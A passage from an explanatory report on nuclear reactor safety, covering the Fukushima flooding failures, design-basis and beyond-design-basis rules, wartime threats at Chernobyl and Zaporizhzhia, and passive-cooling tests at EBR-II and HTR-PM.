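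By about ten that night, radiation levels inside the reactor building showed that the core was probably damaged. At 04:00 on 12 March, a fire engine began injecting fresh water one tonne at a time, driving back to a tank for refills. By the formula above, Unit 1's decay heat could still boil away a tonne in about six minutes. TEPCO later concluded that some of the water had flowed into other pipes and never reached the core.

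Unit 3's batteries survived the flooding because they stood half a storey higher than those of its neighbours. Its operators could still monitor the reactor, and they switched off other equipment to make the batteries last. Two pumps driven by the reactor's own steam cooled the core in turn for about 35 hours. The operators then shut down the second pump because they feared it would break, and planned to switch to a fire pump. The fire pump could only work at low pressure, and the valves meant to release the reactor's pressure would not open. The core had no cooling for more than four hours, until workers connected batteries taken from cars and opened the valves.

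Unit 2 lost its batteries like Unit 1, but operators had started its steam-driven pump by hand before the second wave. The pump was designed to run for at least four hours with battery power to control it, but it ran for nearly three days without any. Engineers believe that the reactor overfilled until water entered the steam line and slowed the pump, which kept the reactor's water level roughly steady. They also think floodwater in the basement cooled the pool that received the pump's steam. The pump was not designed to run this way, and nobody could rely on it to do so. It failed on 14 March, and fire engines could not inject seawater until that evening.

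The reactors also damaged one another. At 15:36 on 12 March, hydrogen from Unit 1's core exploded in its building. The explosion wrecked a temporary power supply and a seawater hose that workers had set up a few minutes earlier. Two days later, the explosion at Unit 3 cut the hoses again and shut a valve needed to relieve pressure in Unit 2's containment. Unit 4 had no fuel in its reactor, but its building also exploded because gas from Unit 3 reached it through a shared exhaust pipe.

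The plant lost its equipment in minutes, but its cores over about three days. That delay in principle left time to restore cooling. But much of the time depended on chance features of the layout, such as Unit 3's batteries being raised half a storey, and each failure made the remaining work harder and more dangerous.

### Why flooding produces a cliff edge

Inspectors visited the plant in May 2011 and reported in the IAEA's *The Great East Japan Earthquake Expert Mission* (2011) that equipment failures under flooding are "generally not incremental", and that waves above the estimated height therefore led to cliff-edge effects.

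Shaking loads every part of a plant, but as it grows, the weaker parts tend to fail first, and a steel frame that has started to bend can still carry weight. A switchboard in a dry basement, by contrast, is unaffected by the sea outside until water comes over the door sill. The basement can then fill within minutes, whether the sea is half a metre or five metres above the sill, and everything on that floor fails together.

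This also defeats redundancy. Suppose that each of *n* diesels has a probability *p* of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the probability of losing all of them is *pⁿ*, which for two diesels and *p* = 0.01 is one in 10,000. If they all stand in basements that flood when the water level *H* passes a height *h*, then

P(all fail) ≥ P(H > h)

and *n* does not appear on the right-hand side. More diesels in the same basements would make no difference to a flood.

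The comparison between the two hazards is not entirely fair, because the tsunami was four times as high as the licensed figure, while the shaking was at most a little over twice the original one. Shaking can also cause common-cause failure, as it did with the power lines. The argument for a cliff edge rests on how water disables equipment. Going under water was enough to stop the seawater pumps, for example. Most of them were still standing after the wave, and a week later, without making repairs, workers restarted the ones that cooled one of Unit 6's diesels.

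Two of the choices that put equipment in the water's path also helped protect the plant against earthquakes. Building on low ground gave the buildings a rock foundation. The diesels at Units 5 and 6 stood on the lowest basement floor because heavy machines vibrate less there and are easier to secure against shaking. Both choices were reasonable under a fault model that included strong earthquakes and a three-metre tsunami.

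### Other reactors hit by the same tsunami

The diesel that survived at Unit 6 saved Unit 5 as well. Hirose (2025), in *The Accident at TEPCO’s Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations*, says it survived because it stood at ground level and did not need a seawater pump. The two air-cooled diesels at Units 2 and 4 had both advantages and still became unusable, so the position of the switchgear mattered just as much.

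TEPCO had added all three air-cooled diesels in the 1990s to prepare for severe accidents. It chose air cooling because the existing seawater system had no spare capacity. The diversity in cooling that saved two reactors therefore resulted partly from this lack of capacity, and not from a flood study.

A cable link between Units 5 and 6 let workers share the power, and temporary submersible pumps replaced the flooded pumps on the shore. Both reactors had been shut down before the earthquake and produced much less heat than Units 1 to 3, which gave workers more time. Both reached cold shutdown on 20 March.

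Fukushima Daini, TEPCO's other plant on the same coast, had four reactors at full power about 12 kilometres to the south. Its main buildings stood at an elevation of 12 metres. The IAEA puts the wave height there at 9.1 metres, although water ran up to 14.5 metres in places. The earthquake produced several trains of waves. Some of them reached Daiichi almost in step and reinforced each other, but at Daini the peaks did not coincide. TEPCO had also made Daini's buildings more watertight after the 2002 estimate. The sea still flooded the shore pumps and some of the buildings, and three reactors lost their normal means of removing heat.

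But one power line from the grid still worked, and so did the control room instruments. About 200 workers laid roughly nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand in little more than a day to carry power from the undamaged parts of the plant to the pumps. Others brought in replacement motors. All four reactors were in cold shutdown by 15 March.

The workers showed what David Woods, an American engineer who studies how people keep complex systems running, calls *graceful extensibility*. In *The theory of graceful extensibility* (2018), he uses the term for the capacity of people and organisations to stretch beyond their planned limits when a surprise occurs. Unlike graceful degradation, which is a property of a design, it concerns what people can add once the plan has run out, such as a cable route that is not in any drawing.

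The workers at Daiichi also improvised, with car batteries, fire engines and seawater from a flooded pit, so Daini's success does not show that it had the better staff. By the morning after the tsunami, 23 generator vehicles had arrived at Daiichi, but water had ruined most of the panels they could have connected to. Daini's workers had a live power line, working instruments and intact reactors. The capacity to improvise depends partly on what the design leaves undamaged, so it cannot replace a design that fails gradually. This capacity is also easier to recognise after a success than to measure beforehand.

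The Onagawa plant, 120 kilometres north of Daiichi, escaped flooding of its main buildings almost entirely because it stood on high ground. In 1970 its owner assumed a wave of only 2 to 3 metres, even lower than TEPCO's figure, but built the plant 14.8 metres above sea level. Later simulations raised the estimate to 9.1 metres and then to 13.6. The tsunami reached 13.8 metres. The ANS gives slightly lower figures for both ground and wave, but by either account the main buildings cleared the water by about a metre. Onagawa's first design basis was as mistaken as Daiichi's, but the height of the site left enough margin to make up for the error. A wave two metres higher might have caused a cliff-edge failure at Onagawa too.

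### Whether a correct height would have been enough

One objection to treating the accident as a lesson about fault models is that this one simply contained a wrong number. TEPCO had calculated a better number in 2008, when it tested a government research body's proposal that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off Japan's east coast. This calculation produced the figure of 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site. TEPCO asked the civil engineers' society to review the assumption and took no interim measures while it waited. The IAEA notes that the regulator did not require any.

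TEPCO's reasons were that the records showed no such earthquake off Fukushima and that both the standard method and other official bodies excluded one. In an earlier trial, TEPCO had estimated the chance of a wave above 10 metres at between one in 100,000 and one in a million per year, though it treated this as a test of the method and not as a real frequency. If the estimate had been right, the chance of such a wave in 40 years of operation would have been at most 0.04 per cent.

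The IAEA answers that the necessary evidence already existed in the 1960s. Earthquakes of magnitude 9.5 and 9.2 had just struck Chile and Alaska, in similar geological settings, and a cautious designer could have assumed one off Japan. This makes the objection strong, because if TEPCO had begun with a 15-metre wave in 1966, it would have had little reason to cut the site down to 10 metres. On higher ground, the diesels, batteries and switchgear would have stayed dry even in basements, provided the basement entrances were above the flood. Pumping would have cost more for the life of the plant, and only the pumps on the shore would still have needed special protection.

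By 2008 the buildings were in place, so an accurate estimate of the tsunami height would have helped less than it would have before construction. TEPCO calculated that the water would reach 9.3 metres in front of Units 1 to 4, just below the level of the main buildings, and would be highest at the ends of the site. A wall based closely on those results could have been high in the south and low or absent along the front. The 2011 tsunami reached 13.1 metres and flooded the whole area around the buildings. Such a wall would probably have reduced the flooding, but it might not have kept the basements dry. A 16-metre wall along the entire shore might have kept them dry, but it would also have had a cliff edge at 16 metres.

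Even the lowest trial results put the water at more than 8 metres, well above the seawater pumps. TEPCO therefore had reason to prepare for losing those pumps long before experts agreed on the highest possible wave.

Other losses had little to do with the estimate. Two diesels at Units 2 and 4 stayed dry but became unusable because water flooded their switchboards one floor below. Unit 1's valves closed because their circuits lost power, and they would have closed whatever the cause of that loss. Gas reached Unit 4 through a pipe that had no damper to stop backflow. Moving switchboards and batteries upstairs, placing some of them in watertight rooms and separating the exhaust pipes would have helped against any wave that left the upper floors dry. These measures cost much less in a new plant than in an old one, where the cable and pipe routes are already fixed.

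They would also have helped against floods that do not come from the sea, which a correct estimate of the tsunami height would not have prevented. In 2007 an earthquake at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another TEPCO plant, broke an underground pipe of the fire-fighting system, and the water flooded part of a reactor building.

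## Nuclear rules for accidents beyond the design basis

Every nuclear plant has a design basis, a list of the events it is designed to withstand. Fukushima Daiichi's included a tsunami of a specified height, earthquakes and the loss of the power grid. For decades, most safety analysis covered only the events on such lists. Regulators have since added requirements for accidents beyond the design basis, some before the 2011 Fukushima accident and many more after it.

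### How design-basis analysis works

The analysis starts from *postulated initiating events*, such as a stopped pump, a broken pipe or an earthquake of a given strength. For each event, engineers calculate how the plant responds under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The plant passes if the calculated response stays within a fixed limit, and engineers do not have to estimate the risk.

*Design Basis Analysis* (2022), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for British inspectors, applies the method to faults that start more often than once in 100,000 years and would have serious radiological consequences if nothing stopped them. The calculation assumes that the safety systems work, except for the one failure among them that would do the most harm (the *single-failure criterion*). Engineers may not count on help from ordinary equipment.

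The classic example is a large pipe break in an American pressurised-water reactor. The engineers assume that the largest cooling pipe breaks completely, that the grid fails at the same moment, and that one of two emergency diesel generators does not start, which leaves half the emergency pumps. In the traditional calculation, they also set the reactor's power 2 per cent above its licensed maximum and the decay heat 20 per cent above a standard curve. Even then, the zirconium tubes around the fuel must stay below 1,204°C, and no more than 17 per cent of their thickness may oxidise.

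Each of these assumptions adds margin, since a real break would probably be less severe. But the margin covers only what the calculation includes. For example, the single-failure criterion gives designers a reason to install a second diesel generator, but not to put it in a different building from the first.

ONR limits the method to a certain range of faults because applying it more widely would put unduly onerous constraints on building and running a plant. It expects other studies to cover the rest, including probabilistic analysis, which estimates how often each chain of failures would occur. The British targets for radiation doses also allow higher doses for rarer faults. For a person off site, the upper level is 1 millisievert for faults expected more than once in 1,000 years and 100 millisieverts for those expected less than once in 10,000 years.

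### The largest break and the small leak

This list of events began with a single hypothetical accident. In the 1950s, the US Atomic Energy Commission judged a proposed reactor by its *maximum credible accident*, the worst one that experts thought could really happen. For most water-cooled reactors this was a break in the largest pipe, and the applicant had to show that the containment building would hold whatever came out. By the mid-1960s, new reactors were so large that a molten core might melt through the containment. The commission therefore focused on emergency cooling to keep the core from melting, and required that this cooling handle the large pipe break. The siting rules still assumed a large release from the core, but into a containment that stayed intact.

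Engineers tended to assume that a plant able to survive the largest break could also survive a smaller one. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure and stuck open. The leak was far smaller than one from a broken main pipe, and the emergency pumps started as designed. But a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and a gauge reading made the reactor system seem too full, so the operators cut back the emergency pumps. The leak continued for more than two hours until someone closed a second valve, and about half of the core melted. The containment held, and little radioactivity escaped.

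The emergency cooling could have coped with the leak if the operators had left it running. A large break is over so quickly that automatic systems handle nearly everything, but a small leak lasts for hours, so operators have time to misread it. The Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American risk analysis, had already found that small leaks contributed more to the risk of a core melt than large ones, so designing for the worst event on a list does not necessarily cover the milder ones.

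After the accident, plants rewrote their emergency procedures around symptoms, such as a falling water level, so that operators could act before they knew the cause. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulating reactors in 1975, also made rules for particular accidents outside the original list. One rule covers a reactor that fails to scram, and another covers a *station blackout*, in which a plant loses all its alternating-current power.

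### Design extension conditions and practical elimination

The IAEA brought such accidents into a common scheme in 2012, in its design standard SSR-2/1, and strengthened the standard in 2016 after Fukushima. Its draft guide to the standard, *Assessment of the Safety Approach for Design Extension Conditions*, describes two groups of these accidents. In the first, such as a station blackout, the fuel must stay largely intact, and any release should be small enough that nobody off site has to shelter or leave. In the second, the core melts, and the containment must keep the release small enough that people need protection only for a limited time and in a limited area. Engineers may analyse both groups with more realistic assumptions than for the design basis.

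The scheme fits into the five levels of defence in depth:

| Level | Purpose | Typical means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation | Careful design, construction and maintenance |
| 2 | Bring abnormal operation back under control | Control systems and automatic shutdown |
| 3 | Control accidents before the core melts | Emergency pumps and diesel generators |
| 4 | Limit the consequences of a melted core | Equipment that protects the containment |
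| 5 | Limit the harm from a release | Sheltering and evacuation |

Some countries put a blackout without core melt at level 3, because the aim is still to save the core, and others put it at level 4 with the core-melt accidents. The choice can affect how much separate equipment a plant needs, because each level should be as independent of the others as practicable.

Some accidents would release so much radioactive material, or release it so early, that levels 4 and 5 could not protect people. An example is a hydrogen explosion that bursts the containment. The standard requires designers to "practically eliminate" these accidents. The IAEA lets them do this by showing either that the accident is physically impossible or, "with a high level of confidence", that it is extremely unlikely.

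Physical impossibility is the stronger claim, but it holds only for the place and conditions it describes. At Fukushima Daiichi, nitrogen kept hydrogen from burning inside the containments, but hydrogen still burned in the buildings around them.

A claim that an accident is extremely unlikely is hard to check against experience. Suppose a designer claims that an accident happens less than once in a million reactor-years. If the true rate is λ, the chance of seeing no such accident in *n* reactor-years is e^(−λn). This chance falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/λ, which is three million reactor-years for a rate of one in a million. The world's nuclear plants have accumulated roughly 20,000. The claim must therefore rest on models of how the plant fails, and the estimate omits any kind of failure that the models don't include.

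The IAEA draft standard also requires margins against cliff edges: the radiological consequences should not jump for accidents "slightly exceeding" those in the design, including design extension conditions. For equipment ultimately needed to prevent a large release, designers must provide an adequate margin against natural hazards greater than the design-basis ones. The draft does not quantify "slightly", so the regulator and the designer have to agree on how far beyond the limit to check.

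### Portable pumps and generators

After Fukushima, American plants adopted a strategy called FLEX, which assumes that a plant has lost all alternating-current power and its normal access to cooling water, whatever the cause. At first the operators rely on batteries and steam-driven pumps, and they switch off other equipment to make the batteries last. They then connect portable pumps and generators stored on the site. Finally, more equipment arrives from one of two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, with delivery planned within 24 hours.

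The NRC ordered these measures in 2012 and made them permanent in 2019 as 10 CFR 50.155. Plants must be able to cool the reactor and the spent fuel and protect the containment, and must plan for outside help to keep doing so indefinitely. A second part of the regulation, as the NRC explains in *The Sunset Rule* (2026), covers the loss of a large area of the plant to explosions or fire, including after an aircraft impact. The American industry estimated that it spent a total of about 4 billion dollars on changes after Fukushima, or roughly 40 million per reactor.

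FLEX works for many causes, but it depends on some of the plant's equipment surviving. The industry's planning guide assumes that batteries and switchboards survive if the plant protects them to its existing design standard. At Fukushima Daiichi, the tsunami flooded both. The regulation also requires operators to protect the portable equipment only against natural hazards as large as those in the design basis. A larger flood might therefore reach the pumps meant for it, unless the operator has chosen to store them higher up.

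### Filtered vents

When a core melts, steam and other gases build up in the containment until it leaks or bursts. A vent lets the gas out before that happens, and a filter removes most of the radioactive material from it. In a common type of filter, the gas bubbles through a tank of chemically treated water and then passes through a mat of metal fibres. These filters are typically designed to hold back more than 99.9 per cent of the radioactive particles and most of the iodine, but they do not stop noble gases such as xenon.

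The filter replaces a possible sudden, large release with a smaller, controlled one. The difference matters most for caesium, which can keep land uninhabitable for decades. Sweden had filters at all its nuclear plants by the end of 1988, and Germany, France and Switzerland also chose them after the Chernobyl accident. However, the vent valve can stick, or somebody can open it too early. Some designs include a disc that bursts at a set pressure and needs no power or operator.

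In 2012, the NRC's staff recommended filtered vents for 31 American boiling-water reactors, most of them similar to those at Fukushima, at an estimated cost of about $15 million each. The benefits that the staff could express in dollars did not cover the cost, and the recommendation relied on benefits they could not price, such as stronger defence in depth. In 2013, the commissioners required vents that would work during a severe accident, but did not require filters.

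People could disagree about whether a filter is worth its cost because the answer depends heavily on the chance of a core melt, which nobody knows to within a factor of five. As a rough calculation, if a reactor has 20 years left to run and a yearly chance of core melt of one in 50,000, the chance of a melt in that time is about 0.0004. A filter costing 15 million dollars then pays for itself only if it would prevent at least 15 million / 0.0004, or 37.5 billion dollars, of damage in each core melt. Japan's government has put the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over 100 billion dollars, but a filter would have prevented only part of that. If the true chance of a melt is five times higher, the break-even figure falls to 7.5 billion dollars.

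### American reforms in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The portable-equipment regulation, 10 CFR 50.155, is not among the main provisions of the reactor-safety proposals that followed. In April 2026, the NRC described the regulation as necessary for adequate protection of the public and used it to justify relaxing a different requirement.

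That 2009 rule requires designers of new reactors to assess the impact of a large airliner. It will now lapse in April 2027 unless the NRC extends it. Objectors argued that 50.155 deals with the response after an impact and cannot replace resistance built into the design. The NRC agreed that the 2009 rule is meant to protect reactors through their design and leave operators less to do, but answered that the rule had never been necessary for adequate protection and that airport and cockpit security had improved since 2009. Both answers may be right, but future designs could still depend more on people and portable equipment after an impact.

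A larger proposal followed in July 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. It would define design basis events and beyond design basis events by how often they are likely to start. Slides from a public meeting, the NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), show how engineers would treat each group:

| Group of events | Analysis |
|---|---|
| Design basis events | Traditional pessimistic methods |
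| Beyond design basis events | Realistic methods, with a check for major uncertainties and cliff edges |
| Remaining events | None, unless a specific regulation requires it |

The new definitions would be compulsory only for future applicants, and the existing rules on blackouts and failed scrams would stay. But the NRC acknowledges that some events without a rule of their own could be excluded as "non-credible". The proposal brings back the idea of a credible accident, now defined by frequency. The check for cliff edges is useful, but it stops at the lower frequency threshold, so the analysis might miss a slightly rarer event that would cause a sudden large release.

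The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 26 February 2027 as the planned date for the final rule. A further proposal in September, which Hale (2026) summarises in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, would set earthquake requirements according to risk. The NRC's draft guidance on site hazards takes a similar approach, under which equipment must withstand rarer events if its failure would do more harm. The forester in the mathematical model placed firebreaks on the same principle, which gives good protection for the money as long as the estimated frequencies of the events are right.

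### Whether the rules only lengthen the list

Design extension conditions are a list of accidents, so critics can fairly call them a longer fault model. In 2011, an NRC task force made a related complaint that the American requirements for accidents beyond the design basis were a patchwork that had grown one problem at a time. It recommended a single coherent framework, but the commissioners did not adopt it.

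The regulation on portable equipment drew sharper criticism. An earlier draft would have required plants to prepare for the flood and earthquake hazards re-estimated after Fukushima, but in 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove this requirement. Jeff Baran, who voted against the change, objected that plants would be preparing for hazards based on outdated estimates from decades earlier. The majority thought a general requirement was unjustified because the NRC was already dealing with the new estimates plant by plant.

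Regulators answer the wider criticism by saying that the additions do more than extend the list. Under the IAEA standard, designers must look for cliff edges beyond the last accident they analyse, and level 4 assumes that the core has melted, whichever failures led there. This answer is weak for a rule about failed scrams, which adds one more accident to the list. It is good for a filtered vent, which reduces the harm from many different core melts, including ones nobody foresaw, provided that the containment is intact and the gas goes through the filter. Portable pumps fall in between, since they can replace many kinds of lost equipment but need a working connection and a crew who can reach it.

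### Faults of war

Designers have generally left acts of war out of the design basis. In the United States, a 1967 regulation explicitly exempts reactor owners from designing against attacks by an enemy of the country. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine exposed nuclear sites to faults caused by acts of war.

On 14 February 2025, a drone carrying explosives hit the New Safe Confinement at Chernobyl, the steel arch over the reactor that exploded in 1986. The arch cost about 1.5 billion euros, and its designers meant it to last 100 years and withstand earthquakes and a strong tornado. The drone tore a hole of about 15 square metres in the outer cladding and set fire to the insulation, which smouldered for about three weeks. Emergency crews cut more than 300 other openings to reach the fire.

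Radiation levels outside did not rise. After an inspection, the IAEA reported in December 2025 that the arch had lost its main safety functions, including its ability to confine radioactive material, but that its load-bearing structure had no permanent damage. A local hit and the firefighting that followed had disabled a whole function. The immediate harm stayed small because the old concrete shelter underneath still stood and the fuel inside gives off little heat. The remaining danger is gradual rust, because the arch protected its steel by keeping the air dry, which it can't do reliably while it leaks.

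Russian forces seized the six-reactor Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine in March 2022. Its design basis included a loss of grid power, but not repeated losses while fighting prevented repairs. In September 2025, the plant lost its last power line and ran on diesel generators for a month, until crews repaired a line under a local ceasefire. The IAEA counted this as the tenth complete loss of outside power since the invasion.

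The Zaporizhzhia plant lost its external power supply twice in November 2026. Reuters' *Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Plant Relying on Generators Again After Losing Internal Power Supply* (2026) covers the first loss, on or just before 8 November. The second, on 25 November, was the 28th time the plant had needed its diesel generators, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). Four of the 19 generators were on standby, and all started automatically.

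To save fuel, the staff then shut down two of the four generators and turned off the site's heating. They also stopped every pump that removed heat from the reactors, planning to restart them from time to time, and kept only the cooling pumps for two spent-fuel pools running. Water temperatures rose but stayed within normal limits. The IAEA estimated that the site had enough fuel to run two generators for more than ten days. World Nuclear News reported in *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026) that the outage lasted eleven days and that crews again needed a local ceasefire to make the repair.

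The generators have so far worked as designed, for much longer and more often than planned, but several outer layers have failed. The plant had ten outside power lines before the war and depended on one by November 2026. In June 2023, the destruction of the Kakhovka dam drained the reservoir that supplied the plant's cooling water, and the staff drilled eleven wells to replace it. In the American FLEX strategy, lorries or aircraft bring help within a day. At Zaporizhzhia, repair crews could reach the line only after the IAEA had negotiated with both armies, and no design can guarantee that such negotiations will succeed.

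The staff could stop the pumps because the reactors had been off for so long. According to the decay-heat formula, each of these 3,000-megawatt reactors gives off only a few tenths of a megawatt of heat after four years, enough to boil away about half a tonne of water an hour. Keeping all six reactors shut down has probably protected the plant more than any equipment added for accidents beyond the design basis, but it has also deprived Ukraine of the output of Europe's largest nuclear plant.

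## EBR-II and HTR-PM: reactors tested with their cooling switched off

The staff at Zaporizhzhia could stop their pumps because the reactors had been off for years. A reactor that loses its pumps at full power normally needs control rods to stop the chain reaction and then a powered system to remove the decay heat. A few designs do not need one or both of these, because rising temperature slows the chain reaction and the decay heat escapes by natural processes. Engineers have tested such designs by switching off the cooling on working reactors: EBR-II in the United States in 1986, HTR-PM in China in 2023, and HTTR in Japan between 2010 and 2024.

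### How heat slows a chain reaction

In a chain reaction, let *k* be the average number of further splits that each split nucleus causes. Power holds steady when *k* is 1 and falls when *k* is lower. *Reactivity* measures the distance from this balance:

ρ = (k − 1) / k

Engineers often measure reactivity in dollars. A small share of the neutrons appears only seconds after a nucleus splits, and this delay keeps changes in power slow enough to control. At a reactivity of one dollar, the chain reaction can sustain itself without these delayed neutrons, and power can multiply in a fraction of a second.

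*Reactivity feedback* is the change in a reactor's reactivity caused by a change in its own temperature or power. If it is negative, a hotter core produces less power. *Passively safe reactors rely on nature to keep them cool* (Argonne National Laboratory, 2002) explains that most of the feedback in a reactor with metal fuel and liquid sodium coolant comes from expansion. When the fuel expands, its nuclei move further apart and neutrons hit fewer of them. The sodium and steel around the core also expand and reflect fewer neutrons back into it.

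Feedback can also be positive. In 1955, operators of EBR-I, an earlier reactor in Idaho, stopped its coolant flow during an experiment with the automatic shutdown disconnected. The heat bent the fuel rods inwards, which raised the reactivity, and part of the core melted.

Most power reactors use uranium oxide, a ceramic that conducts heat poorly, so at full power the fuel is much hotter than the coolant. Hot uranium-238 absorbs more neutrons, which lowers reactivity (the *Doppler effect*). This helps during a sudden surge in power, but it hinders a shutdown without control rods. As the power falls, the fuel cools and the lost reactivity returns, so the coolant has to become much hotter to offset it. Metal fuel conducts heat well and runs only a little hotter than the coolant, so less reactivity returns when the power falls.

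A short calculation shows the size of the difference. Let *D* be the reactivity that a core loses between zero and full power. Suppose that a share *b* of it depends on how much the coolant warms up on its way through the core, and the rest depends on power alone. If the pumps stop and power falls almost to zero, the core regains (1 − *b*)*D*. To cancel this, the warming of the coolant must settle at *x* times its normal value:

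b D (x − 1) = (1 − b) D, so x = 1/b

*Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) gives *b* as at least 0.85 for EBR-II, so *x* was at most 1.18. The sodium normally warmed by about 100°C in the core, so its exit temperature would settle at most about 18°C above normal. If *b* were only a third, it would settle 200°C above normal. The calculation leaves out the brief temperature peak just after the pumps stop and any change in the temperature of the sodium entering the core.

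### Preparing EBR-II

Argonne National Laboratory ran Experimental Breeder Reactor II in Idaho from 1964 to 1994. The reactor produced up to 62.5 megawatts of heat and about 20 megawatts of electricity. Its core, main pumps and a heat exchanger sat in a tank holding 340 cubic metres of liquid sodium at 371°C. Sodium boils at about 900°C at atmospheric pressure, so the pool could absorb a lot of heat before boiling. With the reactor at 1 per cent of full power and no heat leaving the tank, the pool would take about ten minutes to warm by one degree.

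The team worked up to the hardest tests over almost two years and 50 tests, according to a participant's account in Idaho Falls Magazine's *A Look Back* (2021). In June 1984 they simultaneously stopped the pumps and scrammed the reactor from full power, and natural convection of the sodium cooled the core. The first tests without a scram followed in May 1985, at a sixth of full power. The engineers compared the measured temperatures from each test with their predictions before starting the next.

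For the loss-of-flow tests, the team bypassed the scrams that normally respond to low flow and high temperature at the core outlet. They replaced them with a special scram that would act if thermometers in one fuel assembly showed that the core was hotter than planned. Another circuit could drop a control rod if the pumps slowed too fast. The team also cut the power to the motors that move the control rods, so that no rod could withdraw by mistake, though the rods could still fall into the core in a scram.

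### Losing the pumps at full power

Just after the pumps lose power, the sodium flow falls faster than the reactor's power does, and the core heats up. How hot it gets depends mainly on how long the pumps take to stop. The team changed the pump controls so that each pump stayed connected to its motor-generator set, and the momentum of the spinning machinery kept the sodium moving for about 95 seconds. The new controls could also slow the pumps more gradually, to imitate the heavier machinery of a future plant.

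| Time for the main pumps to stop | Small auxiliary pump | Predicted peak cladding temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 600 seconds | Off | 604°C |
| 300 seconds | Off | 672°C |
| 95 seconds | On battery | 802°C |

All three tests began at full power. The temperatures are pessimistic predictions for the steel cladding around the hottest fuel, with an allowance for uncertainty.

The normal limit for an event that might occur during a plant's lifetime was 715°C, so the 95-second test needed separate evidence that the fuel would survive. Engineers heated fuel samples in a furnace, then ran one fuel assembly unusually hot in the reactor until its cladding broke. The break released some fission gas but did no further harm. The engineers used these results to set a new limit that accounted for how long the fuel stayed hot.

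The 95-second test, on 3 April 1986, simulated a station blackout in which the scram also fails. *Demonstration of passive safety features in EBR-II* records that about 60 visitors attended, 13 of them foreign specialists. The core temperature peaked after about a minute and a half, then fell as the feedback cut the power. Planchon later recalled that temperatures had settled near normal operating levels within ten minutes. The measurements agreed well with the predictions, and the test damaged neither the fuel nor the plant.

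A battery still ran the auxiliary pump during this test. In the 300-second test that pump was off, but the main pumps slowed more gradually. EBR-II was therefore never tested at full power with both the fastest coastdown and the loss of every pump.

### Losing the place to send the heat

The reactor was back at full power the same day for the second test, a loss of heat sink. This time the main pumps kept running, but the team stopped the sodium in the secondary loop, which normally carried heat to the steam generators, and kept the emergency coolers from opening. The pool began to warm. The warmer sodium entering the core expanded the structure that held the fuel assemblies, and the power fell.

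Planchon and colleagues show that two numbers are enough to estimate where the warming stops. The core regains 0.30 dollars of reactivity as it goes from full power to zero, and it loses 0.004 dollars for each degree Fahrenheit by which the incoming sodium warms. The two balance at

0.30 / 0.004 = 75°F, or about 42°C

The actual rise was about 45°C, according to *Predicted and measured response of the EBR-II plant*. The sodium leaving the core became cooler because the core, at almost zero power, hardly heated it. The normal scrams were available throughout, but the reactor shut down without them.

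One test could cover many faults. A broken pump in the secondary loop, a stuck feedwater valve and a faulty controller in the steam plant all reduce the heat leaving the pool, and stopping the secondary flow entirely is the worst case of each. The feedback responds to temperature regardless of what raised it, so the designer doesn't have to foresee the cause.

Engineers can also measure the response directly, unlike the frequency of a very rare accident. At EBR-II, the team varied the coolant flow by 30 per cent and saw that the power rose and fell with it. These mild tests were a good guide to the results of the severe ones, and Planchon and colleagues proposed checking new plants the same way.

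They also calculated that larger reactors with metal fuel would behave similarly, but EBR-II was much smaller than commercial reactors. Sumner and Wei (2012), in *Benchmark Specifications and Data Requirements for EBR-II Shutdown Heat Removal Tests*, caution that feedback can worsen or ease a disturbance, depending on the design and the operating conditions. For this reason, American regulators favoured building a prototype when they reviewed PRISM, a later sodium-cooled design. Size matters especially if the sodium boils, because bubbles in a large core can raise the reactivity, and a gradual rise in temperature could then lead to an abrupt change in the reactor's behaviour.

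### Cooling a pebble bed without power

HTR-PM, at Shidao Bay in Shandong, China, has two reactors that share a turbine and can each produce 250 megawatts of heat. Helium gas carries the heat away, and graphite slows the neutrons. Each reactor is fuelled by about 420,000 graphite balls, called pebbles, that are six centimetres across. Each pebble contains some 12,000 uranium oxide particles, coated with carbon and silicon carbide to hold in radioactive fission products. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* reports that the coatings do this up to a proven limit of about 1,620°C.

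Engineers from Tsinghua University tested HTR-PM's two reactors, one on 13 August 2023 and the other on 1 September, each at 200 megawatts. *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, from the German reactor-safety organisation GRS, reports that they cut the power to the helium blowers and feedwater pumps and isolated the steam generators so that no heat could leave through them. In each test, the reactor scrammed and the shutdown rods went in. The engineers kept controlling the helium pressure to protect the equipment.

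Duckett reports in *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test* that temperatures peaked at around 900°C, then fell and levelled off during 50 hours of monitoring. They stabilized within 35 hours, according to IFLScience's *China has created the first ever meltdown proof nuclear reactor*. The decay heat passed through the pebbles and the graphite to the steel vessel, and from there to a passive cooling system around it.

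This works because the core produces little heat for its size, about 3.2 megawatts per cubic metre, or a thirtieth of the figure for a pressurised-water reactor. In a long cylinder that heats evenly and cools only through its sides, the centre is hotter than the edge by

ΔT = q R² / (4λ)

where *q* is the heat released per unit of volume, *R* is the radius and *λ* is how well the material conducts heat. A core with thirty times the power density would need a temperature difference thirty times as large to push out its decay heat. Doubling the radius would multiply the difference by four, while extra height would add nothing, which helps to explain why HTR-PM's core is 3 metres wide and 11 metres tall.

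Because the control rods went in, the tests show that HTR-PM can shed its decay heat without power, but not that it can shut itself down from 200 megawatts. *Simulation and Analysis of Helium Circulator Trip ATWS Test at Full Power* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2009) studied self-shutdown on HTR-10, a Chinese test reactor with a twenty-fifth of the power.

### Japan's tests without control rods

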